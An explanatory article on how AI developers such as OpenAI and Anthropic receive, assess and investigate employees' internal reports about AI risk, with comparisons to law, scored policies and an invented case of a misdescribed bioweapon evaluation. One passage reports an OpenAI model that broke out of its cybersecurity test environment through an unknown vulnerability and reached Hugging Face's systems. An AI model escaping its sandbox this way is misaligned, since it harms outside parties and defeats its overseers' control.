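# How AI developers should handle employees' internal reports about AI risk

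## What counts as an internal report about AI risk

An internal report about AI risk is a concern that an employee or other insider submits to an AI developer, through a channel the company recognises, about a danger arising from a model, a test or a decision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train general-purpose AI models and give the public access to them. They test new models for severe risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and their own staff or paid contractors do much of this testing. When one of those people reports that they believe a test was faulty or a model is dangerous, someone at the company has to decide what the report shows, whether to act on it and when to stop investigating.

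No frontier AI company had published a procedure for internal reports about AI risk before October 2024. The first American state law with whistleblower protection specific to AI, California's SB 53, dates from September 2025.

### What insiders see first

Employees of an AI developer know things about its models that nobody outside can check. They use a model before the public has heard of it. They know how long a safety test ran, what instructions the testers gave the model, and which results the team left out of the published account. They also know who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model.

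Little of this reaches the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an index that scored 14 developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about measures against those risks. Outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used several known defences against theft of the weights, such as access controls and the detection of insider threats. For tests before release, Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure of how much time and access an external tester had and whether the developer paid for the work, because readers may take the mere existence of a test as an assurance of safety. The scores are two years old, and SB 53 has since obliged developers to disclose more, but it still takes an insider to know whether the disclosures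 match the work.

Some dangers also arise before there is a release to document. Developers first use new models inside the company, which is called internal deployment. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, argued that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge at this stage, when hardly anyone but staff can notice them.

Managers need this knowledge as much as the public does, since the head of a large company does not read test logs. Employees tend to bring it to the company first. *Call on AI Companies* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to settle the matter inside their organisation. That figure covers only successful securities cases, so it applies loosely to AI. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article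 had the same impression from his own sources. Almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they came to him, so a concern that a company misses early may well end up in the press.

Transformer reported that executives worry a broad reporting channel could make the company unmanageable or give staff an excuse to hand out trade secrets. Still, the company is the obvious place to report some AI risks, because regulators have no rule to enforce. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal.

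### Five kinds of concern

Suppose a researcher says in a launch meeting that the red team, the people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, had too few days with the new model. This is ordinary technical discussion. Nobody logs the remark, and colleagues answer it on the spot or give the red team more time. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) prefers most safety concerns to start this way because evaluating them takes a lot of context.

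The researcher makes a formal report by sending the same point to the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. Even if the wording is the same, the company now holds a record of the concern, and somebody has to review it.

The channel an employee uses determines whether a concern is a remark or a formal report. In a formal report, the employee can allege that someone broke a rule, warn of a danger where nobody broke one, or object to a decision already made.

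An allegation names or implies a rule and describes conduct that broke it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, as Sherwood News noted at the time. Kokotajlo spoke to the press, but the same claim made inside a company would have the same structure. If a rule required testing, the assessor's question is whether the testing took place.

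An employee can warn of a danger before anyone has broken a rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example based on a real incident that summer. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the example, an employee sees the risk beforehand. Whoever received such a warning would have had to judge how likely the escape was and how bad it would be, since there might have been no violation to look for.

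An objection to a decision already made is different again, because the two sides may agree on every fact. For example, a company's leaders might read the test results, accept the remaining risk and launch the model, while a safety engineer who has read the same results writes that the risk is too high. In its policy, OpenAI asks employees in this position to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

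These kinds of report can overlap. The engineer's objection becomes an allegation if the engineer adds that the leaders never saw a failed test that company rules required them to see. OpenAI's categories overlap too. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which it investigates. It counts noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models for severe risks, as an AI safety concern, which goes to a review that OpenAI does not regard as a formal investigation. A skipped test could fall into either category, depending on whether somebody skipped it on purpose, which may still be unclear when the report arrives.

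### Closure, firing and other terms

In this field, "dismissal" can mean an assessor ending the review of a report or an employer ending a person's employment. Both can happen within weeks of each other in a dispute about retaliation, so "the dismissal was unjustified" could refer to either. Here, "closure" always means the decision to end the review of a report, whatever the finding, and "firing" means ending someone's employment. Closure does not imply that the reporter was wrong, since an assessor may close a report that proved correct once the company has fixed the fault.

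The other basic terms have the following meanings.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The person who submits an internal report (never a journalist) |
| Assessor | The person or team that decides what the report shows and what happens next |
| Triage | The first sorting of a report by subject, seriousness and urgency, before anyone gathers facts |
| Substantiated | Describes a report that the evidence supports, once someone has inquired into it |
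| Motive | The reason why someone reports, such as concern for the public, a grudge or hope of gain |
| Good faith | A condition that laws and policies define differently: sometimes honest or reasonable belief, sometimes also the absence of malice |
| Reasonable belief | A belief that the reporter holds and that someone with the same knowledge could sensibly hold, even if it proves wrong |
| Protected disclosure | A report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the reporter |
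| Retaliation | Harmful treatment of a person because that person made or supported a report |
| Safety framework | A developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for acting on the results |

### How developers came to publish their procedures

The first published procedure followed a dispute over the exit agreement that people signed when they left OpenAI. Kokotajlo had worked there for two years on governance and safety, mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. The agreement became public on 17 May, when the news site Vox described it. Vox reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they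 had already earned.

Kokotajlo had refused. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, he said that the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, reports that news outlets estimated the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million.

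OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox article. In a memo that NBC Los Angeles described from CNBC's reporting, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised publicly. He said that he had not known about the equity terms. According to AIWI, Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. By the memo's account, Kokotajlo never lost his equity, but when he refused to sign, he had good reason to expect that he would.

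On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society, and cannot all be trusted to share this information voluntarily. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient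 because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to leave vested pay alone when such criticism comes;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff criticise openly, with trade secrets protected;
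- to refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

Hilton and colleagues qualified their last request by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. On their view, the case for going straight to the public depends on how good the available reporting process is, so the design of the company's part in that process is more than a matter of personnel policy.

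The letter made no specific accusations. Sherwood News warned that anyone looking for startling ones would be disappointed, but said the agreements themselves might explain why. In reply, OpenAI pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee and to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline it had opened in April 2024. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements violated federal whistleblower law. Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators.

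In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its procedure for handling employees' concerns. The policy, OpenAI (2024), sent allegations of misconduct to staff who investigate them, and concerns about business or policy choices, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. Its list of examples included AI safety only where a law, regulation or company policy had been violated. A warning of danger that involved no violation therefore had no category of its own and would presumably have gone back to the team whose work it concerned. OpenAI added a separate category for AI safety concerns when it rewrote the policy in January 2026.

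Campaigners at the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) attribute OpenAI's publication of its policy to public pressure over the exit agreements, whereas OpenAI has said it had long had the policy. Both can be true, and the order of events suggests that the pressure at least affected when OpenAI published it. Anthropic followed with a policy on non-compliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the end of January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published nothing.

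### The evaluation example

The following case is invented. It is called "the evaluation example" because AI researchers call a test of a model an evaluation.

A frontier AI developer tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, then releases the model with a safety report. In the report, the company states that the testers used strong prompting, with detailed instructions, worked examples and several attempts at each question. Prompting matters because a model may answer a hard question well with detailed instructions but badly without them.

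An engineer who maintains the company's testing software submits an internal report to the compliance team. The engineer says the testers ran the biological-weapons test with weaker prompting than the safety report describes, using short instructions, no worked examples and a single attempt at each question. The engineer signs the internal report and identifies the logs of the run, but makes no claim about who chose the weaker prompting, why they chose it, or what a stronger test would have found.

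The company had passed the engineer over for promotion six weeks earlier. The engineer does not mention this in the report, but their manager knows, and the assessor soon finds out.

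## How a report moves through a company and who judges it

The engineer's report in the evaluation example has reached the compliance team, and what happens next depends on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed procedures, which differ most in who assesses reports. OpenAI puts its compliance department in charge of the process, while Anthropic by default sends reports to the official who also approves model releases.

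### OpenAI's misconduct track

OpenAI opens an investigation when a report contains a credible allegation that someone broke a law or a company policy. We assume for now that the engineer's report qualifies, because a company rule required strong prompting and somebody deliberately ignored it. If it didn't qualify, it would probably go through OpenAI's separate track for AI safety concerns.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. The team is typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal, and it often works with HR. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a vague report, but the engineer has identified the run's logs, which should be enough to start on. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may also notify the Audit Committee of its board.

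Next, the investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. In the example, that means comparing the logs with the safety report and finding out from the testers who chose the short instructions and why. The investigator or another suitable team then tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.

At OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as HR staff, and then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI does not specify who that manager is. If it is the head of the testing team, someone with a stake in the outcome would help decide it. The initial check for conflicts of interest may not catch this, since OpenAI describes that check as part of choosing the investigating team.

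OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the initial report, barring extenuating circumstances. It also tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter, and shares as much about the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow. For some concerns, such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces, it may follow up 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether the reporter needs support or has suffered retaliation. Its examples don't include safety reports, so the engineer could not count on this follow-up and would have to report any retaliation themselves.

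This version of the policy dates from 12 January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) still presented it as current in July. It clearly improves on the three-page policy of 2024. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and judged that the new one addressed eight of them significantly or in part, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no way for reporters to appeal an outcome, and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee for those who disagree with one.

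### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's published procedure is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic first published the procedure in December 2025. It released a revision to staff in February 2026 and posted it online on 24 March. Anthropic (2026) says the revision added reporting channels, aligned the procedure with the third version of the RSP, and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations.

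The informal route suits someone who is unsure what they have seen, because they can ask questions before accusing anyone. An engineer who finds a single-attempt run in the logs may not know whether Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) requires more than that, or whether a colleague ran a stronger test elsewhere. If the engineer submits a formal report, the July 2026 version of the RSP requires the company to investigate it promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and its findings. Because these duties apply to reports, an employee who wants a finding on file should submit one.

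Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who puts the RSP into practice. Jared Kaplan held the role in December 2025. Anthropic lists the RSO's other duties as including approving decisions to develop or deploy models and interpreting the RSP. In the evaluation example, the RSO approved the release partly on the strength of the biological-weapons test. The RSO must now decide whether wrongly describing a test breaches the RSP at all and, if so, whether the engineer is right that it happened. Even a scrupulous RSO would find it hard to judge that report as impartially as someone with no part in the release.

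Anthropic staff can choose to send a report to someone other than the RSO, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. When a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. According to AIWI, the December version sent such reports to the company's president. The newer wording would still allow that if the president sits on the board, because Anthropic does not require the board member to be independent of management. The wording is also unclear about when a report "concerns" the RSO. The engineer accuses nobody, and the RSO may have approved the launch in good faith after reading the same inaccurate description as everyone else. On a cautious reading, the RSO's approval of the launch is reason enough to give the report to somebody else.

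Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of noncompliance, including those it did not substantiate, so a director can ask why the company rejected three similar complaints in a row. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic notifies the board promptly and may inform the public. But if the RSO wrongly finds the engineer's report unsubstantiated, the board may not hear of it for up to three months, while the model stays on sale.

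### The legal minimum

Both companies must also comply with California's SB 53, which requires the larger frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees can use it to report in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the statute. The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and its response. AIWI lists further duties: quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice to employees about their rights, and a separate path for reports that implicate senior leaders.

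The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give the reporter feedback. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the directive's protection extends to reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026.

The table compares the published commitments with these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic no credit for either European deadline.

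| | OpenAI (misconduct) | Anthropic (RSP breaches) | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Aims for 2 business days | No set deadline | No separate deadline | 7 days |
| News for the reporter | Update within 30 days, notice at the end | No set deadline | Monthly updates | Feedback within 3 months |
| News for the board | Audit Committee in some serious cases | Quarterly, or promptly for a substantiated material risk | Quarterly, to officers and directors | None |

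OpenAI's written policy is much faster than the European deadlines require, but it does not meet the Californian ones. After the 30-day update, OpenAI promises no more updates until the case ends, whereas SB 53 requires one every month. AIWI also found no commitment to quarterly reports. OpenAI may well do both in practice, but employees cannot tell from the policy.

These deadlines stop a company from leaving a report unanswered, and the monthly rule gives the reporter regular chances to ask what has happened. But a company could meet them all and still run a poor inquiry. Three months is also a long time when the public already has the model, as in the evaluation example.

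### What other developers have made public

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, sets out two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its whole policy, including channels, deadlines, responsible departments and guarantees of independence. At the second, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many were anonymous, how many reporters complained of retaliation and what share of them later left. No leading AI developer has reached the second level. AIWI asks every company to reach at least the first.

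The campaigners argue that a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, so a company loses nothing by publishing it. They also found that a large share of the current and former insiders they interviewed did not know about their employer's system or did not understand it, and some did not dare to ask. One former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no figures for these interviews, so they do not show how common the problem is. They do suggest a practical benefit of publication, which is that employees can read a public document at home without anyone at work noticing.

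AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is generous, since California had enacted SB 53 three months earlier.

Google DeepMind still had no public policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Google's general code of conduct lists channels through which employees, contractors and other extended staff can raise concerns, and it forbids retaliation against them. Google described its system in more detail in its answers to the institute's survey.

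Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot obtain. Meta told the institute that it was also writing a protocol for AI risks. Employees will be able to report breaches of the company's safety framework, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and can do so anonymously. These reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two recipients' titles suggest that they help to build the models or to declare them safe.

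xAI has no public policy. It has stated that employees have protections when they alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked why it kept its internal policy private, xAI replied only that the policy applied to xAI employees.

The institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, including by publishing yearly statistics. Microsoft is not among the nine companies that the institute rated in 2026. The statistics cover whistleblowing in general, but they suggest that size and commercial secrecy do not prevent a technology company from reaching AIWI's second level. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published such figures.

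### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also rates the quality of the policies. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the company's answers to its survey, and gave 0 where it had no information. Most of the items are based on an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), the guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU directive. The institute added the rest to cover concerns specific to AI.

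These are the 2026 scores of the five American developers.

| Area (number of items) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage (8) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of reporters (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system itself (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
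| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although OpenAI offers this through its Integrity Line and AIWI had counted it as a strength of even the 2024 policy. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Conversely, the institute gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the written policy. OpenAI's survey answers may explain the difference. Some of the printed averages also don't match the items beneath them. Google, for example, has four scores of 10 for its AI provisions but an average of 9.

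Google's result needs more caution than the others because it comes from the company survey. The institute scored Google's own description of a policy that nobody outside the company can read in full. AIWI mentions a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's system among the bottom three.

The institute gave Anthropic full marks for having independent and expert investigators, which is hard to reconcile with the duties of the company's RSO. On a neighbouring item, whether an impartial person receives the reports, it gave Anthropic only 5, Google 8, and OpenAI and Meta 3 each.

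The low scores are more informative than the ranking. On appeals to an independent body, Google scored 5 and every other company scored 0. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from the previous edition, gave all eight companies 0 on this measure. In 2026, no company earned a point for measuring whether its system works or for having an outsider audit it. Meta earned its 2 for oversight entirely through staff training. A zero may mean only that the company disclosed nothing, but outsiders are still left with two companies' promises and almost no evidence of how either treats an actual report.

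### Who should judge

The people who ran the biological-weapons test know the most about it. They could probably explain quickly why they allowed a single attempt per question and whether anyone did a stronger run. But they would be embarrassed, or worse, if the engineer turned out to be right, so although the assessor needs their evidence, they should have no vote on the outcome. The same applies to whoever approved the safety report and to the engineer's manager, who may have influenced the promotion decision.

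Compliance staff had no part in the test, and they know how to interview people and keep records. They can check some of the engineer's report themselves, since anyone can see that the logs show one attempt where the safety report describes several. But they will need a specialist to judge whether the difference could have hidden a dangerous ability, and the nearest one is likely to be one of the testers. A neutral compliance officer would then be relying on technical advice from someone with a conflict of interest. OpenAI's compliance team consults "relevant subject matter experts" on AI safety concerns, and AIWI found it unclear whether they come from inside or outside the company.

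The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group quoted by AIWI, warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass it on to the government. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep those discussions out of a later retaliation case. AIWI welcomed the transfer of the coordinating role from Legal to Compliance, but could not tell how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives.

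Internal audit deserves more attention than these procedures give it. Internal auditors check whether other departments follow the company's rules, and they usually answer to the board's audit committee, which gives them some independence from the executives they examine. The engineer's central allegation is that a document does not match a log, and auditors routinely handle such discrepancies. Few of them could say what a properly prompted model might have done, so they too would need technical help. OpenAI does not name internal audit among the teams that typically lead its investigations.

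A board of directors can overrule everyone else in the company, so it is the right recipient for a report about the chief executive or the RSO. But it is poorly suited to fact-finding, because directors meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know from the executives. They are more useful as a check on other people's assessments, provided they are skeptical of the figures. A quarter without any reports may mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody trusted the channel. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer costly lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies attract more reports, but either way a high number is not in itself a cause for alarm.

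Outside evaluators can be both expert and independent, though few are. Anthropic sets out what independence requires in its rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may have neither a financial interest in Anthropic nor a family member, partner or housemate at the company. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic does not apply these rules to the assessment of employees' internal reports. It pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover the substance of its decisions.

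The same criteria would work well for internal reports, but not many organisations meet them. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named three outside testers with no financial ties to it: the American and British government institutes for AI testing, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Other specialist firms that test its models had no share in its governance, but OpenAI did not list them as free of financial ties. METR had declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. An organisation that helped to test a model before release would also be judging its own work if someone later called those tests inadequate.

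No single group has the knowledge, independence and time to do all the work, so the company has to divide it. Someone from compliance or internal audit who has no stake in the launch and can report directly to a board committee should run the inquiry. A technical expert who did not work on the disputed test should advise them in writing, so the board can later see who gave the advice and what it was. In a large company, the expert can come from another research team. If everyone with the right skills took part in the decision, or if the report concerns a senior executive, the company should bring in someone from outside despite the delay. The inquiry need not be slow for a report like the engineer's, since comparing the log with the safety report might take a day.

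### Anonymity

If the engineer had wanted to report anonymously at OpenAI, they could have used the Integrity Line, by voice or in writing. OpenAI says that it has no access to metadata that could identify the reporter, and that it sends any questions through the same system. Anthropic, according to AIWI, takes anonymous reports through a commercial tool called NAVEX. Such systems typically give the reporter a password or case number, which they can use to log in later, read messages and reply. The monthly updates in SB 53 more or less depend on a system like this, because a company cannot send updates to someone it has no way to reach.

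An inquiry into an anonymous report depends on whether the reporter logs in again. If a signed report omits which run it refers to, the investigator can ask and get an answer the same afternoon. If the report is anonymous, the investigator has to post the question and wait. If no answer comes, a true report may end up among those OpenAI considers too vague to investigate. Replying can also reveal who the reporter is. An assessor will want to know how the reporter got the information, and an answer like "I maintain the testing software" effectively identifies them. OpenAI may invite anonymous reporters to a meeting, but it lets them choose whether to attend, and many will refuse to avoid being identified.

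An anonymous reporter can reduce the need for follow-up questions by putting everything in the first message, including the date of the run, the location of the log, and the sentence in the safety report that the log contradicts. But the same details narrow down who could have written the message. Perhaps five people at the company can open those logs, and only one of them maintains the software. The testers can work out who complained without any metadata once an investigator asks them about that run.

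The number of people who know the same information therefore protects a reporter more than the software does. Anthropic has committed to showing its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so an anonymous objection to something in them has at least 200 possible authors, while a complaint about a single test run has only a handful. Anthropic expects these readers to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much, and the wide circulation makes that safer for them.

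An assessor can make the reporter harder to identify by asking for information carefully. They can request the logs of a dozen runs when they are interested in one, or get them from a system administrator without telling the testers why. They should never forward the reporter's own words, since colleagues recognise each other's phrasing. But if only one person could have noticed the fault, no technique will hide them for long, and the assessor should say so at the outset so that the reporter doesn't rely on anonymity the company cannot provide.

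For someone in the engineer's position, a signed report that the assessor keeps confidential may work better. The assessor knows whom to ask and can later check how the company has treated them, while the testers learn only that someone is looking at their work. The reporter has to trust the assessor, though, and such trust is scarce. One insider told AIWI that they expected using the official channels to bring subtle, indirect consequences more than open retaliation such as firing. Written limits on who may learn the name would help. OpenAI has such a rule in the part of its policy that covers the European Union. Unless the law requires disclosure, the company needs the reporter's explicit consent before it tells anyone beyond authorised staff who the reporter is, or gives them information that could reveal it. Its general promise to all staff is to share names strictly on a need-to-know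 basis, and it does not mention consent.

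## Judging a report by its content

The engineer in the evaluation example claims that the safety report misdescribes a test, and identifies the logs that would prove it. An assessor can check the claim against those logs before learning anything about the engineer, including the missed promotion.

### The criteria

OpenAI sends a "credible allegation" to its investigators but does not define "credible". The word could mean that the reporter was in a position to know, that documents support the claim, or that the danger sounds plausible. A report can have any one of these qualities without the others, so it is better to judge nine things separately.

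| Criterion | What the assessor asks | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Can the company do anything about the subject? | Yes. It ran the test, wrote the safety report and sells the model |
| Specificity | Does the report identify a model, an event or a document? | Yes, one run of one test |
| First-hand knowledge | Did the reporter see this or hear about it? | First-hand for the logs, none for what the testers intended |
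| Checkable evidence | Could somebody else confirm or refute the claim? | Yes, by comparing the logs with the safety report |
| Severity | How bad is the harm if the report is right? | Very bad if the weak test hid a dangerous ability, otherwise slight |
| Likelihood | How probable are the claim and the harm? | The mismatch is probable, the harm is not |
| Urgency | What does the company lose by waiting? | The public is already using the model |
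| Reversibility | Can the company undo the harm later? | It can withdraw the model, but users keep what they learned |
| Added knowledge | What does the company learn that it did not know? | Depends on what the people who approved the release knew |

A report can be specific without being checkable. If an employee writes, "On 4 March the head of testing told me to stop looking," but nobody else was in the room, the assessor may never be able to confirm it. First-hand knowledge matters most in a case like that, and much less when documents exist. Even if the engineer had only heard about the weak prompting from a tester, the assessor could settle the question just as well from the logs.

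Judging likelihood means estimating both whether a report's claims are true and whether harm will follow. In the evaluation example, the engineer is probably right about the logs, but it is much less likely that the model has a dangerous ability, that the weak test missed it and that somebody will use it. An assessor who gives the engineer's report a single probability will either overrate the danger or underrate the fault in the safety report.

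Urgency depends on how soon the company needs to act, so it should be judged separately from severity. A grave flaw in a test that the company won't use until next year can wait a month, whereas a trivial discrepancy is urgent if the system will delete the relevant logs on Friday. Reversibility depends partly on how the company released the model, because a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

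A subject can be within the company's control and still fall outside its reporting policy. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies explicitly covered misleading statements about AI capabilities, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practice, like the one in the engineer's report. xAI selected this option, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI has since rewritten its policy, and its examples of AI safety concerns now include gaps in red-teaming and launch processes, which should be broad enough to cover the engineer's report.

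"We already knew" is an easy way to dismiss almost any report, so developers need a stricter test of whether a report adds knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear power, has a good one in *What is an Allegation*. A fault that a plant's operator has already logged for correction does not count as an allegation unless the person raising it can explain why the operator has mishandled it or will do so. If the testers had filed a ticket about the weak run and booked a stronger run for the next day, the engineer's report would add little. If the ticket had been open since before the launch, the report would add that nobody had acted on it.

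The assessor should also find out whom "we" refers to. When OpenAI reviews an AI safety concern, it aims to determine whether the right decision-makers had enough information. In the evaluation example, the testers knew how they had prompted the model, but whoever approved the release may have read only the inaccurate description.

### Vague warnings and precise complaints

Suppose the company's hotline receives two more messages, also invented, on the same day. One reads, "The new model is going to get a lot of people killed and management doesn't care." In the other, an employee points out that the biological-weapons test is dated 3 March in the safety report but 5 March in the logs.

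The warning describes the gravest harm possible but does not identify the model, the ability that makes it dangerous or anything the reporter saw, so the assessor has nothing to check. Ordering a rerun of every safety test would be guesswork. The sensible first step is to write back the same day and ask which model the reporter means, what they saw, who else saw it and whether anything is about to happen. The reporter may have been vague for a good reason, such as fear that details would identify them.

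The assessor can check the complaint about the date without a conversation, by confirming the error in the logs, and can have the team correct the safety report within hours. If the date is one of several errors, the assessor also learns something about how the team wrote the report.

A scoring system that added up the nine criteria might give both messages the same middling score and the same place in the queue. The warning would wait for days, even though someone should ask a question about it within hours. The message about the wrong date would be held for an investigation it did not need.

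The NRC handles vague accusations in much the same way. Under its *Management of Allegations* (2024), when a claim of wrongdoing is too vague to act on, the agency's review board first recommends that staff try to get more detail from the person who made it. The board typically asks the plant's operator for information only after staff have tried this or another route, such as an inspection.

Some vague reports are so urgent that the assessor should act while still asking for details. If an anonymous reporter writes that somebody is copying the model's weights tonight, the assessor should have the security team restrict access immediately and ask the reporter who is doing it.

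### Thresholds in other fields

Three documents bear on how much a report must establish before somebody has to act on it. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Institutional Assessments* (2025) explains the test for research misconduct at institutions that receive Public Health Service money. *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?*, from the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), describes how the agency screens disclosures from federal employees. ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), is a voluntary international standard for organisations of any kind. Together with the NRC's programme, these documents cover a wide range of settings.

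| | What the report must show | What this triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Research-misconduct rule | Apparent fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in funded research, described credibly and specifically enough that someone can identify potential evidence | The institution secures the records and opens an inquiry |
| OSC | A "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing of a listed kind, or of a substantial and specific danger to the public | The head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back |
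| NRC | Any impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated nuclear activity | A review board decides how much work the concern needs |
| ISO 37002 | No minimum for triage | Someone sorts and prioritises the report, takes preliminary measures and assigns it |

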